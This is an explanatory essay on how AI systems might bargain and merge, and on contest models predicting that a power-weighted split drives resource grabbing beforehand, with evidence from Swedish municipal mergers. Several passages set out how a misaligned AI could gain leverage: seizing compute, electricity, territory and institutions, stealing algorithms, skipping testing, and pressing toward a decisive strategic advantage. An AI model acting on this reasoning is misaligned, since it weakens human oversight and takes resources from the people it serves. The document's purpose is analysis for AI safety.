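# Grabbing resources before a merger of AI systems: how a split by power can drive escalation, and how to prevent it

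## How AI systems could merge and why the split would follow power

A merger of AI systems is a hypothetical deal in which two or more AI systems hand their resources to one successor, which pursues a compromise between their goals. People who write about AI safety have discussed such deals since at least 2008, mostly as an alternative to war between very capable systems whose goals conflict. In the usual version, each side's goals count in proportion to its relative power, meaning its chance of winning if they fought instead of merging. A side that expects this kind of split has a reason to grab resources beforehand, meaning to build up whatever would help it win, such as compute (the chips and data centres on which AI systems run), territory or new capabilities.

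No AI systems have merged in this sense. The reasons to expect a merger, and to worry about the period before one, come from theory and from comparisons with people, firms and states that have pooled or divided their resources.

### Utility functions and weighted sums

A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. To find an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. Under standard decision theory, an agent is rational if it picks the option with the highest expected utility.

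Two AI systems with utility functions U1 and U2 could build a successor whose utility function is w1U1 + w2U2, where the weights w1 and w2 add up to 1. Suppose the first system's goal is to make paperclips, the second's is to make staples, and the successor can choose among three plans for their joint resources.

| Plan | U1 (paperclips) | U2 (staples) | Score with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Score with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
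|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly paperclips | 80 | 20 | 56 | 68 |
| Each metal to its best use | 55 | 60 | 57 | 56 |
| Mostly staples | 15 | 90 | 45 | 30 |

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the successor chooses the middle plan. If the weights change to 0.8 and 0.2, it chooses the first plan, and the result for staples falls from 60 to 20. So the two parents have to bargain over the weights.

A parent's weight in the successor's goal can differ from its share of the resources. Suppose one parent values paperclips and the other staples, and their successor gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and has 100 units of a single resource to divide. If each parent's utility is the number of units that go to its goal, the successor will put all 100 into paperclips, because each unit adds 0.6 to its total score there and only 0.4 in staples. If each parent's utility instead grows with the logarithm of its units,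 so that each extra unit matters less than the one before, the same weights produce a 60 to 40 split. Parents who want a particular division therefore have to choose weights, or some other device, that will produce it.

All this presumes that an AI system has something like a utility function. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines an argument, inspired by Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that sufficiently advanced systems will behave as if they maximised expected utility. The evidence on today's language models is mixed. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews several tests and reports that the choices of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 mostly satisfied economists' conditions for consistent choice, and that later generations departed from rational choice less than earlier ones. It also covers *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika, Yin and colleagues found that larger models largely satisfy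 the axioms of expected utility. Other researchers covered in the review found that language models misapply Bayes' rule, the formula for revising beliefs in the light of new evidence, although training improved this a great deal. Consistent answers to test questions also don't show that a system has a goal it could write down and pass on to a successor, so the weighted sum is best read as an idealisation.

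### Trading against merging

Much of this discussion started with Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a short post to the SL4 mailing list that compares two ways for a pair of corporations to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of those costs but take on agency costs for as long as the merged company exists. Agency costs are the losses that arise when the people who run an organisation pursue goals other than those of its owners.

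Dai argued that two AI systems face the same choice, but that merging could suit them much better. They would build a third AI that optimises a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each parent has to check only once, during construction, that the successor will optimise the agreed function. Dai thought this much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running, which is roughly what two AIs would need to do to trust each other as separate trading partners. If the analysis is right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single agent.

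Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves. A group of them could adopt a common utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify and enforce the change. That process might stop when only two blocs remained, because no third party would be left.

The weak point is the one-time check, which Dai offered in a few lines as a plausible guess, without giving a method. Developers cannot confidently determine a present-day AI system's goals from its parameters, so the claim that merging takes few resources depends on a technique that nobody yet has. Still, the comparison requires only that verifying a new system take fewer resources than policing a rival indefinitely, which is a lower bar than perfect verification.

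Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, formalized the same arrangement under the heading "Two agents building a third". The two agents can be individuals, companies or states. Critch observed that if they cannot agree on what the joint machine should do, they fall back on separate machines that compete. Between states, that could mean an arms race that leaves each side less time to make its systems safe.

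### Goals that a weighted sum cannot serve

Two months after the first post, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, found a problem with the scheme. In the example, one AI gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. Another has the same utility function for staples. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for instance after a ruinous war or if each converts half, so they have something to gain from a deal.

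Yet a successor that maximises the sum of the two functions will pursue whichever goal has the better chance of success, even if the difference is tiny. The AI with the slightly worse prospects can foresee this and will refuse to merge. Both AIs would accept a successor that gave each goal a roughly even chance, but an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a gamble between two options to the better of the two.

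The parents could instead hold the lottery before the successor exists. Both hand over control, a random draw that both trust picks one goal, and the successor then pursues only that goal. In Critch's model, the machine likewise draws a random number at the start and uses it to choose permanently which policy it will follow.

The lottery's odds can be uneven. Suppose the paperclip AI would win a war with probability 0.6 and the staple AI with probability 0.4, but one war in five would destroy so much that neither could reach its threshold, whoever won. War then gives them success rates of 0.48 and 0.32. A lottery with odds of 60 to 40 gives them 0.6 and 0.4, so both do better by merging. Each still has the same incentive to grow strong first, because relative power now sets the odds of the lottery instead of the weights.

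Dai's other example is about beliefs. Two AIs find a locked safe, and each attempt at the combination costs a dollar. Each AI values the contents at 3 units and the best alternative use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90 per cent sure it knows the combination, but they disagree on what it is. Separately, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from its guess and would try it. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a probability of 0.45, expect only 1.35 units from it, and try neither. Since the two AIs know this, they would not merge.

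Critch proved a general version: when the parties hold different beliefs, maximising a fixed weighted sum under a common set of beliefs is not in general Pareto optimal, meaning that another policy could make one party better off without hurting the other. An optimal joint machine has to judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs, and over time it must give more priority to the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. If the first AI's combination opened the safe, the weight on that AI's goals relative to its partner's would grow by a factor of at least nine, because it had given the event a probability of 0.9 and its partner at most 0.1. Critch's result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have stopped revising them in response to one another, which is a demanding assumption for rivals in the middle of a negotiation.

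### The value handshake

Most people first meet the idea of a value handshake in "The Hour I First Believed", an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum, quotes the essay and calls the value handshake a "proposed" form of trade between superintelligences, AI systems far beyond human ability. Alexander imagined that humans build an AI that turns the universe into paperclips, while aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that turns it into thumbtacks. The two AIs meet in the middle.

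The two superintelligences could fight, but Alexander listed several reasons against it. Either might lose and disappear. War would divert resources from making paperclips and thumbtacks to making weapons. The winner might be too weak afterward to resist a third party, and the loser might have a scorched-earth option that ruins everything. Both could also probably predict the result, so fighting would tell them nothing new.

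A treaty that gave each half the universe would avoid all this. Alexander thought they could do better by merging into one superintelligence that holds both sets of values in proportion to each side's strength, or to its chance of military victory. If both agree that the paperclip AI would win with probability 60 per cent, they rewrite themselves as a successor that converts the universe into paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Where some materials suit paperclips and others thumbtacks, the successor can put each to its best use without any trading, and it presents a united front to outsiders. The parents have to agree on the 60-40 mix as a result, because if they simply counted paperclips and thumbtacks, setting the weights at 0.6 and 0.4 would not produce it.

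Alexander's essay was published on April Fool's Day, so he could deny having meant it. Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of notes on the essay, nonetheless treats its account of value handshakes as basically accurate, but cautions that an AI that starts out with a different way of making decisions may never come to accept such deals, however capable it becomes. The short explainer *What is a "value handshake"?* describes two outcomes, both of which give stronger AIs a larger share. AIs with incompatible utility functions might divide the universe into separate regions sized by military strength, and those with compatible functions might merge.

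### Why strength decides

The split would follow power because it depends on what each side could get without a deal. Suppose two sides contest a prize V = 100, which represents all the resources either could use. The first side would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 10. The first side's fallback payoff, which is what it can expect without an agreement, is 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50. The second side's is 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Neither has any reason to accept less. The fallbacks add up to 80, so a peaceful deal leaves 20 more units to divide, and both sides would prefer any division that gives the first side more than 50 and less than 70 to war. These divisions are the bargaining range.

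The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard answer to where in the range the parties will settle, which is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. Here that means maximising (s − 50)(70 − s), where s is the first side's share, which gives s = 60. When war would cost both sides the same, Nash's rule gives each side its chance of victory times the prize. If war would cost the first side 5 and the second 15, the first side's share rises to 65, because a side's power in this setting includes its ability to hurt the other more than the other can hurt it.

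A side that expects more from war would reject an equal split. If the first side had a 0.8 chance of victory, for example, its fallback would be 70, which is more than half. The parties also have no agreed standard of fairness to use instead. *Gains from trade* describes an effort at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, to find a single way of resolving negotiations. Maximising a weighted sum of utilities seemed clearly right to the people involved, but every method they tried for choosing the weights had problems. By contrast, both sides can at least try to estimate the odds in a war.

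However, the more destructive a war would be, the less closely the split has to follow power. If each side lost 40 by fighting, the fallbacks would drop to 20 and 0, and the first side would accept anything above 20, including an equal split. A power-based split is close to forced when fighting would do little damage and one side is much more likely to win, but it is only one of several possible conventions when fighting would ruin both.

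Even a peaceful merger can leave the weaker party worse off. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining guarantees each side only its fallback, which can be less than it had before the two met. In Mohseni's model, an AI that neither needs humans nor cares about them will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before AI only if the fraction of its output they could destroy exceeds the share of resources they need to live as well as they did. If that share is a tenth, humans must be able to destroy more than a tenth of everything the AI produces.

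### Who the parties would be

An aligned AI has the same goals as the humans it is meant to serve, so its share of a merger effectively goes to them. A misaligned AI's goals conflict with theirs, and it gives them anything only because they can still supply something or do damage. People who trust their own AI therefore have a reason to support its resource grabs, just as a misaligned AI has a reason to grab resources for itself.

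Companies and states complicate this. Mohseni notes that if an AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the bargaining party is the people who control it, and Critch's leading case is two nations deciding whether to deploy one powerful system together. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a leading company, OpenBrain, with two competitors only one month behind it. The scenario departs from one ending of the group's earlier scenario, in which OpenBrain discovers that its best model is misaligned and shuts it down. A coalition, meaning a group of AI systems with any humans or states behind them that bargains as one party, may thus contain members who disagree about what it is bargaining for. For example, a company could believe that its AI is winning a share for the company while the AI is winning one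 for itself.

Alignment may weaken an AI's bargaining position. The post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that a corrigible AI, one that lets humans shut it down or change how it works, seemingly could not merge with an AI that does not accept the same control, because the merged AI would have to both accept and reject human correction. If merging confers a large advantage, safety methods that rule it out would leave human-aligned systems weaker, and so worse off if negotiations fail. The post also casts doubt on the economist Robin Hanson's hope that humans could live off their property under laws that AIs keep for their own sake, because AIs that can merge would not need laws to keep peace among themselves.

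The 60 per cent in Alexander's story and the 50 and 30 in the war example depend on how much compute, territory and capability each side holds on the day of the merger, and each side can work to increase its share until then. Some writers expect rational AIs to avoid this contest by merging at once, but that depends on whether they can trust each other's promises. If they cannot merge at once, and power at the time of the merger sets the shares, each side has a reason to gain more power before it.

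## Working out how much a power-based split rewards grabbing

In economics, a contest is a situation in which rivals spend resources to win more of something. Economists have applied the same small model of contests to wars, lobbying and lawsuits, and it gives a first estimate of how much each side would grab before a merger. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, define conflict as an interaction in which parties choose costly inputs that work against one another. Grabbing fits this definition because anything that raises one side's share of a merger lowers the other's by the same amount.

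### Two equal sides

The prize is still V = 100, and x1 and x2 are what the two sides spend on grabbing, in the same units as the prize. The simplest assumption is that power is proportional to spending, so that side 1 would win a war with probability x1/(x1 + x2). If war would cost both sides the same, a power-based merger gives side 1 that fraction of the prize, and its payoff is

V × x1/(x1 + x2) − x1.

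The economist Jack Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that such a fraction can represent either a party's chance of victory or its share of the prize. A party that is indifferent to risk values the two equally. The calculation therefore applies whether the successor divides the resources between two goals or a lottery picks one of the goals.

Suppose side 2 spends 25. Side 1's options look like this:

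| Side 1 spends | Side 1's share of the prize | Side 1 keeps, after its spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28.6 | 18.6 |
| 20 | 44.4 | 24.4 |
| 25 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| 30 | 54.5 | 24.5 |
| 40 | 61.5 | 21.5 |

Side 1 does best by spending 25 as well. Side 2 faces the same choice, so neither side can gain by changing only its own spending, which makes their choices a Nash equilibrium.

For any V, one more unit of spending raises side 1's fraction of the prize by x2/(x1 + x2)², which is worth V times that amount. Side 1 should keep spending until this gain falls to 1, the unit spent, which happens when V × x2 = (x1 + x2)². For side 2 the condition is V × x1 = (x1 + x2)², so x1 and x2 must be equal. Calling both of them x gives Vx = 4x², so x = V/4. With V = 100, each side spends 25, receives 50 and is left with a net gain of 25. An agreed equal split with no grabbing would have given each side 50,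 so the contest uses up half the prize.

Side 1's best reply to any x2 is √(V × x2) − x2. If V is 100 and side 2 spends only 4, side 1 should spend 16, which wins it 80 per cent of the prize. Side 2's best reply to 16 is 24, and side 1's best reply to 24 is 24.99. Further replies get closer to 25 but never pass it. Once a rival spends more than 25, the best reply shrinks as the rival spends more. It is 24 against 36, 9 against 81 and zero against 100, because at that point a side would spend more than it won. So a side never has a reason to spend more than a quarter of the prize in this contest, whatever its rival does.

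Promises of restraint are hard to keep here. If both sides promised to spend nothing, a side that broke the promise and spent 1 would take the whole prize and keep 99. If they agreed to spend 10 each, each would keep 40, which is more than in the race, but a side that secretly spent 21.6 would keep 46.8 and leave its partner with 21.6. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one could later gain by breaking it.

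### Expecting a merger instead of a war

In this model, sides arm just as much when they expect to merge as when they expect to fight. In the earlier war example, fighting reduced each side's payoff by 10, however much it had spent beforehand. A fixed loss does not change how much a side gains from an extra unit of power, so two equal sides would spend 25 each in either case. They would keep 15 each after a war and 25 each after a merger.

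Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007) reached the same result in *Economics of Conflict*, using a model where arms use up resources that the parties would otherwise turn into goods, and where war destroys part of those goods. Parties who expect to settle according to their chances of winning arm as much as parties who expect to fight. If war would instead destroy part of a fixed prize, expecting a merger makes grabbing worse. Suppose fighting would ruin a fifth of the 100. Sides that expected war would compete for 80 and spend 20 each, while sides that expected a merger would spend 25 each. The merging sides would still be better off, netting 25 each instead of 20, but they would have spent a quarter more on grabbing.

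The political scientist James Fearon has modelled the same motive among states, which arm because military strength determines what they get in later bargaining, even if no war follows. In both settings, the parties build up first and divide afterwards. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) shows that how much they arm depends on the division rule they expect to use.

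Whether an expected merger will set off a race depends partly on what would happen without it. If the realistic alternative is war, the two sides already have most or all of the incentive to grab resources, and the prospect of merging adds little. If the alternative is a peaceful world in which law or custom protects what each side has, the prospect of a power-based merger creates a new incentive to grab.

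### When power costs one side less

Let c1 and c2 be the cost of a unit of power to side 1 and side 2. Side 1's payoff is then V × x1/(x1 + x2) − c1 × x1, and the two conditions become V × x2 = c1 × (x1 + x2)² and V × x1 = c2 × (x1 + x2)². Dividing one by the other gives x1/x2 = c2/c1, so side 1's share is c2/(c1 + c2). In the table, c1 is fixed at 1.

| Side 2's cost per unit of power | Side 1's share | Each side spends | Side 1 keeps | Side 2 keeps |
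|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 22.2 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 | 6.25 |
| 9 | 90 | 9 | 81 | 1 |

Both sides spend the same amount in every row, but the side that builds power more efficiently gets more power for it. As the gap in efficiency widens, both spend less, because the weaker side gives up on most of the prize and the stronger side needs to spend less to stay ahead.

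Skaperdas and Vaidya write this kind of advantage as a number ψ, the chance that one side wins when both have spent the same, which is c2/(c1 + c2) in the terms used here. Their examples of possible sources are better military technology and favourable geography. Between AI systems, the advantage could come from a secure supply of chips or from a lack of scruples, since a misaligned system that ignores the law and skips testing may spend less on each unit of power than an aligned system that obeys the law and tests. If caution doubled what the aligned side had to spend per unit, its share would fall from a half to a third, and what it kept would fall from 25 to 11.1.

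Unequal costs also limit what the sides can agree on. At a cost ratio of 3 to 1, side 1 expects to keep 56.25 from the race, so it would turn down an equal split even though neither side would spend anything on grabbing. It would accept 75 to 25, which would also give side 2 25 instead of the 6.25 it would keep by racing. The side with lower costs prefers racing to an equal split once its cost advantage passes about 2.4 to 1.

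### How decisive extra power is

Power may not be proportional to spending. The formula economists use most often raises each side's spending to an exponent m, so that side 1's share is x1^m/(x1^m + x2^m). The exponent measures how decisive the contest is. If side 1 spends 60 and side 2 spends 40, side 1's share is about 55 per cent when m is 0.5, 60 per cent when m is 1, and 69 per cent when m is 2.

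Two equal sides each spend mV/4, which is 12.5 when m is 0.5, 25 when m is 1, and 50 when m is 2. At m = 2, their combined spending equals the whole prize. When m is above 2, the formula no longer holds, because a side would do better to drop out than to spend mV/4. Economists usually assume that m is at most 1, partly so that a stable pair of choices exists.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a way to derive m from the role of luck in battle. Each side's performance is its spending multiplied by a random factor, and a higher m means that chance matters less. So m would be high between AI systems if a small lead in capability reliably produced victory, and low if surprise or hidden flaws often decided the outcome. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of such formulas when they wrote, and nobody has observed AI systems fighting over shares. The 25 therefore only illustrates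 the mechanism, and the true amount could be several times larger or smaller.

The shape of the formula matters as much as m. Under the ratio formulas above, a side that spends nothing loses everything to a rival that spends a little. Hirshleifer compared them with a logistic curve, in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' spending. Side 1's share is then 1/(1 + e^(k(x2 − x1))), where k sets how much a given lead in spending matters. With V = 100 and k = 0.02, the first unit of grabbing wins a side only about half a unit but uses up a whole one, so neither side grabs at all. The same is true for any k below 0.04. At higher values the calculation often has no stable pair of choices, so economists use this version less.

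Which version of the model fits AI therefore depends on what would happen to a party that stopped building while its rival carried on slowly. If it would soon be defenceless, the ratio version is the better guide. If it would keep roughly its present position, a small difference in power might not be worth the resources needed to gain it. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights*, likewise found that conflict is not inevitable even when parties who can coerce each other meet only once. In that model, one party can dominate the other even when they cooperate, so the absence of a race does not guarantee a fair outcome.

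### Why the richer side does not always win

So far both sides could spend as much as they liked. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a version where each side starts with its own resources and must divide them between making arms and making goods. The sides then pool the goods and split them according to power. This is close to a merger in which both sides pool everything.

Suppose side 1 starts with 70 units and side 2 with 30, and every unit can become one unit of arms or one unit of goods. With m = 1, both put 25 units into arms. That leaves 50 units of goods, which they split evenly because they are equally strong. Side 1 ends up with 25 units instead of 70, and side 2 with 25 instead of 30. The poorer side has put more than four-fifths of its resources into arms and the richer side little more than a third.

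If side 1 starts with 90 units and side 2 with 10, side 2 puts all 10 into arms and side 1 responds by putting in 21.6. Side 2 ends with 21.6 units of goods, more than twice what it started with, and side 1 ends with 46.8.

*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) gave this pattern its name. Poorer contenders often gain on richer ones because they have more reason to fight hard, and the richer side pulls further ahead only when the conflict is decisive enough. Garfinkel and Skaperdas caution that the complete levelling in the first example depends on simple assumptions about production. Under other assumptions, the richer side still ends up with more.

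A second asymmetry is in productivity. Say both sides have 20 units of resources, and side 1 can make 4 units of goods from each while side 2 can make only 1. Side 1 gives up more goods for each unit it diverts into arms, so it diverts 8.3 units and side 2 diverts 16.7. Side 2 is then twice as powerful. Side 1 produces almost 47 of the 50 units of goods but receives only 16.7. Skaperdas found the same inverse relation between power and resources when he valued resources by what they could produce.

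This implies that the more useful AI system may not do better in a merger. A company or an aligned AI with many good uses for its chips gives up more by diverting some of them to gaining power than a misaligned system, which gives up very little because it has no such uses.

These results weaken when the same resource is both productive and a source of power. In the model, resources add nothing to a side's strength until the side turns them into arms. But a data centre that serves customers can train a stronger model next month, so a side rich in compute has power before it turns any resources into arms. Hirshleifer's paradox should therefore apply most to parties whose wealth is hard to convert into power, such as a country with a large economy but few chips, and least to the companies that own the chips.

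### Grabbing that stays useful after the merger

The basic contest assumes that everything spent on grabbing is gone by the time of the merger. Some of it could still be useful to the merged successor. A missile may be worthless, but a power station would still produce electricity. Let b be the fraction of what each side grabs that remains useful, so the successor has V + b(x1 + x2) in resources. Side 1 receives the fraction x1/(x1 + x2) of this, which includes b × x1 of the added amount, so it gets back the fraction b of what it put in. Each unit of power therefore uses up a net 1 − b units of resources instead of 1, and each side now grabs V/(4(1 − b)).

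With b = 0.5, each side grabs 50. Half of the combined 100 remains useful, so the successor has 150 to divide. Each side receives 75, subtracts the 50 it spent, and keeps 25. With b = 0.9, each side grabs 250 and still keeps 25. If b reached 1, grabbing would waste nothing and the amount grabbed would have no limit in the model.

So the useful part of grabbing makes the race bigger without making the parties any better off. For any b below 1, they each lose 25 compared with an agreed equal split, because none of this building would have been worth doing for its own sake. A race that consists mostly of building data centres may look like ordinary economic growth, and much of what it produces is useful. But any harm that increases with the amount of building, including the risk of a disaster, grows with b even though the parties' net loss stays the same.

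Taking power from a rival raises a side's share more than building the same amount, because it also weakens the rival. Suppose each side holds 25 units of power. If side 1 builds one more, its share rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. If it takes one from side 2, its share rises to 52 per cent, which is about twice the gain. The ratio is higher for a side that is already ahead. At 75 units against 25, building one more raises side 1's share by about a quarter of a percentage point, while taking one raises it by a full point. Taking adds nothing to what the successor will have, and it is the kind of grabbing most likely to provoke an attack.

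Whether the prize is fixed also matters when a new party joins. Hausken's *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* compares contests over a fixed prize with contests in which the parties also produce. A newcomer to the first kind competes for the same prize, while a newcomer to the second enlarges the total. In the fixed-prize contest, n equal parties competing for a prize V each spend V(n − 1)/n². If the prize is 100, three parties would each spend 22.2 and keep 11.1, and four would each spend 18.75 and keep 6.25. Each party grabs less than in a two-party contest, but three parties together use up two-thirds of the prize, and four use up three-quarters. If AI companies approached a merger as several rivals instead of two coalitions, the total waste would be larger unless the newcomers brought enough new resources to make up for it.

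### What would count as power

The model treats power as one quantity. In practice, an AI system could strengthen itself in several ways, which differ in how fast they work, whether they can take power from a rival, and how much they add to total power.

| Source of power | How fast a side can gain it | Whether a side can take it from a rival | Whether it enlarges the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Months to buy and install chips, years to build chip factories | Yes, by intrusion, seizure or buying up scarce supply | Yes, until the chips become obsolete |
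| Electricity and land | Years for power stations and grid connections | Yes, by force or by buying supplies and sites first | Power stations do, land does not |
| Territory, including space | Slowly by settlement, quickly by conquest | Yes, by force | Only if it would otherwise have gone unused |
| Algorithms | Months or more to discover, minutes to copy | A side can copy them, but the rival keeps its own | Yes, but a second copy adds nothing |
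| Control of institutions | Slowly by persuasion, quickly by a coup | Yes, since one side's control usually excludes the other's | Rarely |

Compute has a high b if the merger comes soon. Chips lose value as better ones appear, so if a side buys them ten years before a merger, most of the power they give it will be gone by then. An early purchase is valuable for what the side can do with the chips in the meantime, such as training a system that designs better chips.

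Electricity may be a bottleneck. If a side cannot get enough of it to run its chips, more chips do not raise its share. A rival could exploit this by reserving sites and grid connections that it has no plans to use. It would gain power by denying them to others, and b would be close to zero, although to outsiders the reservations would look like preparation for growth.

Productive and redistributive grabbing are hardest to tell apart when the resource is territory. If a merged successor could reach the asteroids or other stars itself, they are already part of the prize V, and claiming them early changes the shares but adds only the time saved. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to appropriate the Moon and other celestial bodies, but such a rule restrains only parties that expect someone to enforce it.

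Better algorithms multiply the value of compute. If two sides have equal power and one doubles the efficiency of its systems, its share rises from a half to two-thirds without any new chips. Efficiency is worth most to the side with the most compute, which is another reason to doubt that poorer parties would always catch up. A side that steals an algorithm gets what took the owner months to discover, and the owner's share falls even though it still has the algorithm. If both sides discover the same method independently, half the effort is wasted because the successor needs the method only once.

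Control of institutions covers laws, courts, regulators, armies and public opinion. Skaperdas and Vaidya extend the contest model to lobbying and litigation by replacing weapons with the capacity to persuade. A party builds this capacity through long-term investments, such as think tanks and permanent staff, and current spending on lawyers and lobbyists. The formula also includes the decision-maker's bias. If two parties present equally strong evidence to a regulator that starts out 70 per cent inclined towards one of them, that party has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Influencing who becomes the regulator can therefore take fewer resources than producing better arguments, and this influence does not benefit the successor.

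An AI system's share also depends on how much of its power the other side can check. A secret weapon would help its owner in a war, but it cannot raise the owner's share in a negotiation if the rival does not know about it. To bargain with a hidden capability, an AI system would have to reveal or demonstrate it, and might lose the advantage of surprise. Visible assets such as data centres are easier to bargain with, so an expected merger should shift effort towards power that a rival can check.

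### When the incentive is weak

Diminishing returns limit the race most directly. If doubling a side's spending raised its power by only about 40 per cent, the contest would have m = 0.5, and each side would spend 12.5 and keep 37.5. This could happen if the sides acquired chips faster than the electricity to run them, or if they had already made all the easy improvements to their algorithms.

A side may also value extra resources less as its share of the prize grows. Suppose 30 units would completely satisfy side 1, while side 2 always wants more. Side 1 spends 9, just enough to secure 30 per cent, and side 2 spends 21, so total grabbing falls from 50 to 30. A side that needs only a small part of the universe to flourish, as many people might, has much less reason to race for the rest. It still has to spend something, because a rival with unlimited wants will take whatever it leaves undefended.

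When a merger is close, the parties have little time to gain power beforehand. If each side has time to grab only 5 units, both will grab 5 and keep 45. Each would still have a strong reason to grab more, since another unit of power would bring in five times what was spent on it, but they lack the time to get it. A short deadline therefore favours the fastest kinds of grabbing, such as copying a rival's algorithms or seizing control of an institution. The deadline protects the parties only if they believe it will hold. If the date slips, each side has a reason to use the extra time to grab more.

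The same arithmetic applies when the prize is enormous. If V is everything a superintelligent successor could ever use, no company or state today has resources worth a quarter of it, so each side would spend all it could. The race would then absorb a large part of the present economy but only a small part of the eventual gains, rather than half the prize as in the basic example.

Doubt about whether power will matter works more simply, by shrinking the prize worth racing for. If each side thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that power will set the shares, and that otherwise the shares will not depend on it, that prize is 40 and each side spends 10. Doubt only about whether the merger will happen does not help if the parties would otherwise fight, because power would decide the fight too.

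A large lead also weakens the incentive to grab power. Suppose side 1 already holds 64 units of power, left over from earlier activity. Side 2's best choice is to spend 16, which wins it 20 per cent of the prize for a net gain of 4. Side 1 then has no reason to add anything. If side 1 held 100 units, side 2 would not compete. In *Power Consolidation in Groups*, Papazyan (2025) describes a similar pattern among three players who accumulate power over time. Closely matched players have strong incentives and build up at similar rates. If one player outmatches the others, incentives weaken and rising costs prevent the others from catching up.

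This conclusion can reverse if winning now makes it easier to win again. Mehlum and Moene (2005), in *Fighting against the odds*, studied struggles in which holding power gives a side an advantage in fighting, for instance through control of the army and police. Because winning also brings this advantage, fighting may become more intense as the sides become less equal. AI development could have this structure if a system used its compute to improve itself, because a lead this year would make next year's gains easier. A party that was falling behind might then see the present as its last chance to compete, and the leader would have a reason to press on until it had a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of all future resources. Whether a large lead makes the race more or less intense therefore depends on how much of the lead carries over from one year to the next.

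## Checking the prediction against human mergers, quotas and experiments

The contest model predicts that parties who expect to divide a prize by power will build up power first. No AI systems have merged, so the evidence here comes from people, who have often known in advance that they would pool or divide something. Local governments have waited years for mergers that their parliaments had already ordered, and fishing fleets have waited for governments to divide a stock of fish. Economists have also paid volunteers to compete for prizes in laboratories, where they can compare what people spend with what the model predicts.

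### Borrowing before a municipal merger

In 1946 the Swedish parliament approved a plan to merge most of the country's rural municipalities, and the mergers took effect at the start of 1952. By law, each new municipality inherited the debts and assets of the old ones. Until the merger, the old councils controlled their own budgets, so a council could borrow money, build something for its residents and leave most of the repayment to its neighbours. The average merging municipality joined partners with 6.6 times its own population. The residents of a municipality with that ratio would repay about 13 per cent of what it had borrowed.

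Jordahl and Liang (2006), in *Merged Municipalities, Higher Debt*, compared 1,980 municipalities that were about to merge with 300 that were not, from 1947 to 1951. After adjusting for income, population, density and location, they estimated that the coming merger raised debt by 28.7 kronor per person. Debt in the merging municipalities rose by 27.7 kronor per person, so the merger could account for the whole increase. That was 2.8 per cent of what residents earned over the five years, or about 14 per cent of one year's income.

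The result depends on the adjustments. Without them, debt rose by 37.7 kronor more per person in the municipalities that did not merge. Those municipalities were richer and had about four times as many people, so the raw comparison is unreliable. Jordahl and Liang also used a second method, which predicted from land area which municipalities would merge. It gave an effect of about 60 kronor, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero.

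If councils were passing on their debts, those with the largest partners should have borrowed the most, because they would repay the smallest share. The unadjusted figures do not show this pattern.

| Inhabitants | Partners' population, as a multiple of the municipality's own | Rise in debt, merging municipalities (kronor per person) | Rise in debt, other municipalities (kronor per person) |
|---|---|---|---|
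| Up to 500 | 14.8 | 37.3 | 12.0 |
| 501 to 1,000 | 5.3 | 40.6 | 2.7 |
| Over 1,000 | 1.9 | 46.6 | 69.2 |

Among the merging municipalities, the largest added the most debt per person. Even after adjustment, Jordahl and Liang found no sign that having larger partners led a council to borrow more. The timing is also odd for last-minute borrowing, because debt in the merging municipalities grew faster than elsewhere in 1948 and 1949, shortly before the municipal elections of 1950, but more slowly than elsewhere in the final two years before the merger.

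Later studies found the pattern that was missing in 1952. *Do merging local governments free ride on their counterparts* (Tyrefors, 2009) examined a later Swedish reform. It measured a municipality's incentive by its population relative to that of the merged municipality, and found a large effect on debt. In an earlier version of the paper, municipalities that made up a small part of the new unit added more debt per person. Jordahl and Liang objected that this method adjusts only for characteristics that researchers can observe, while political preferences and ties between neighbours may also have influenced who merged with whom.

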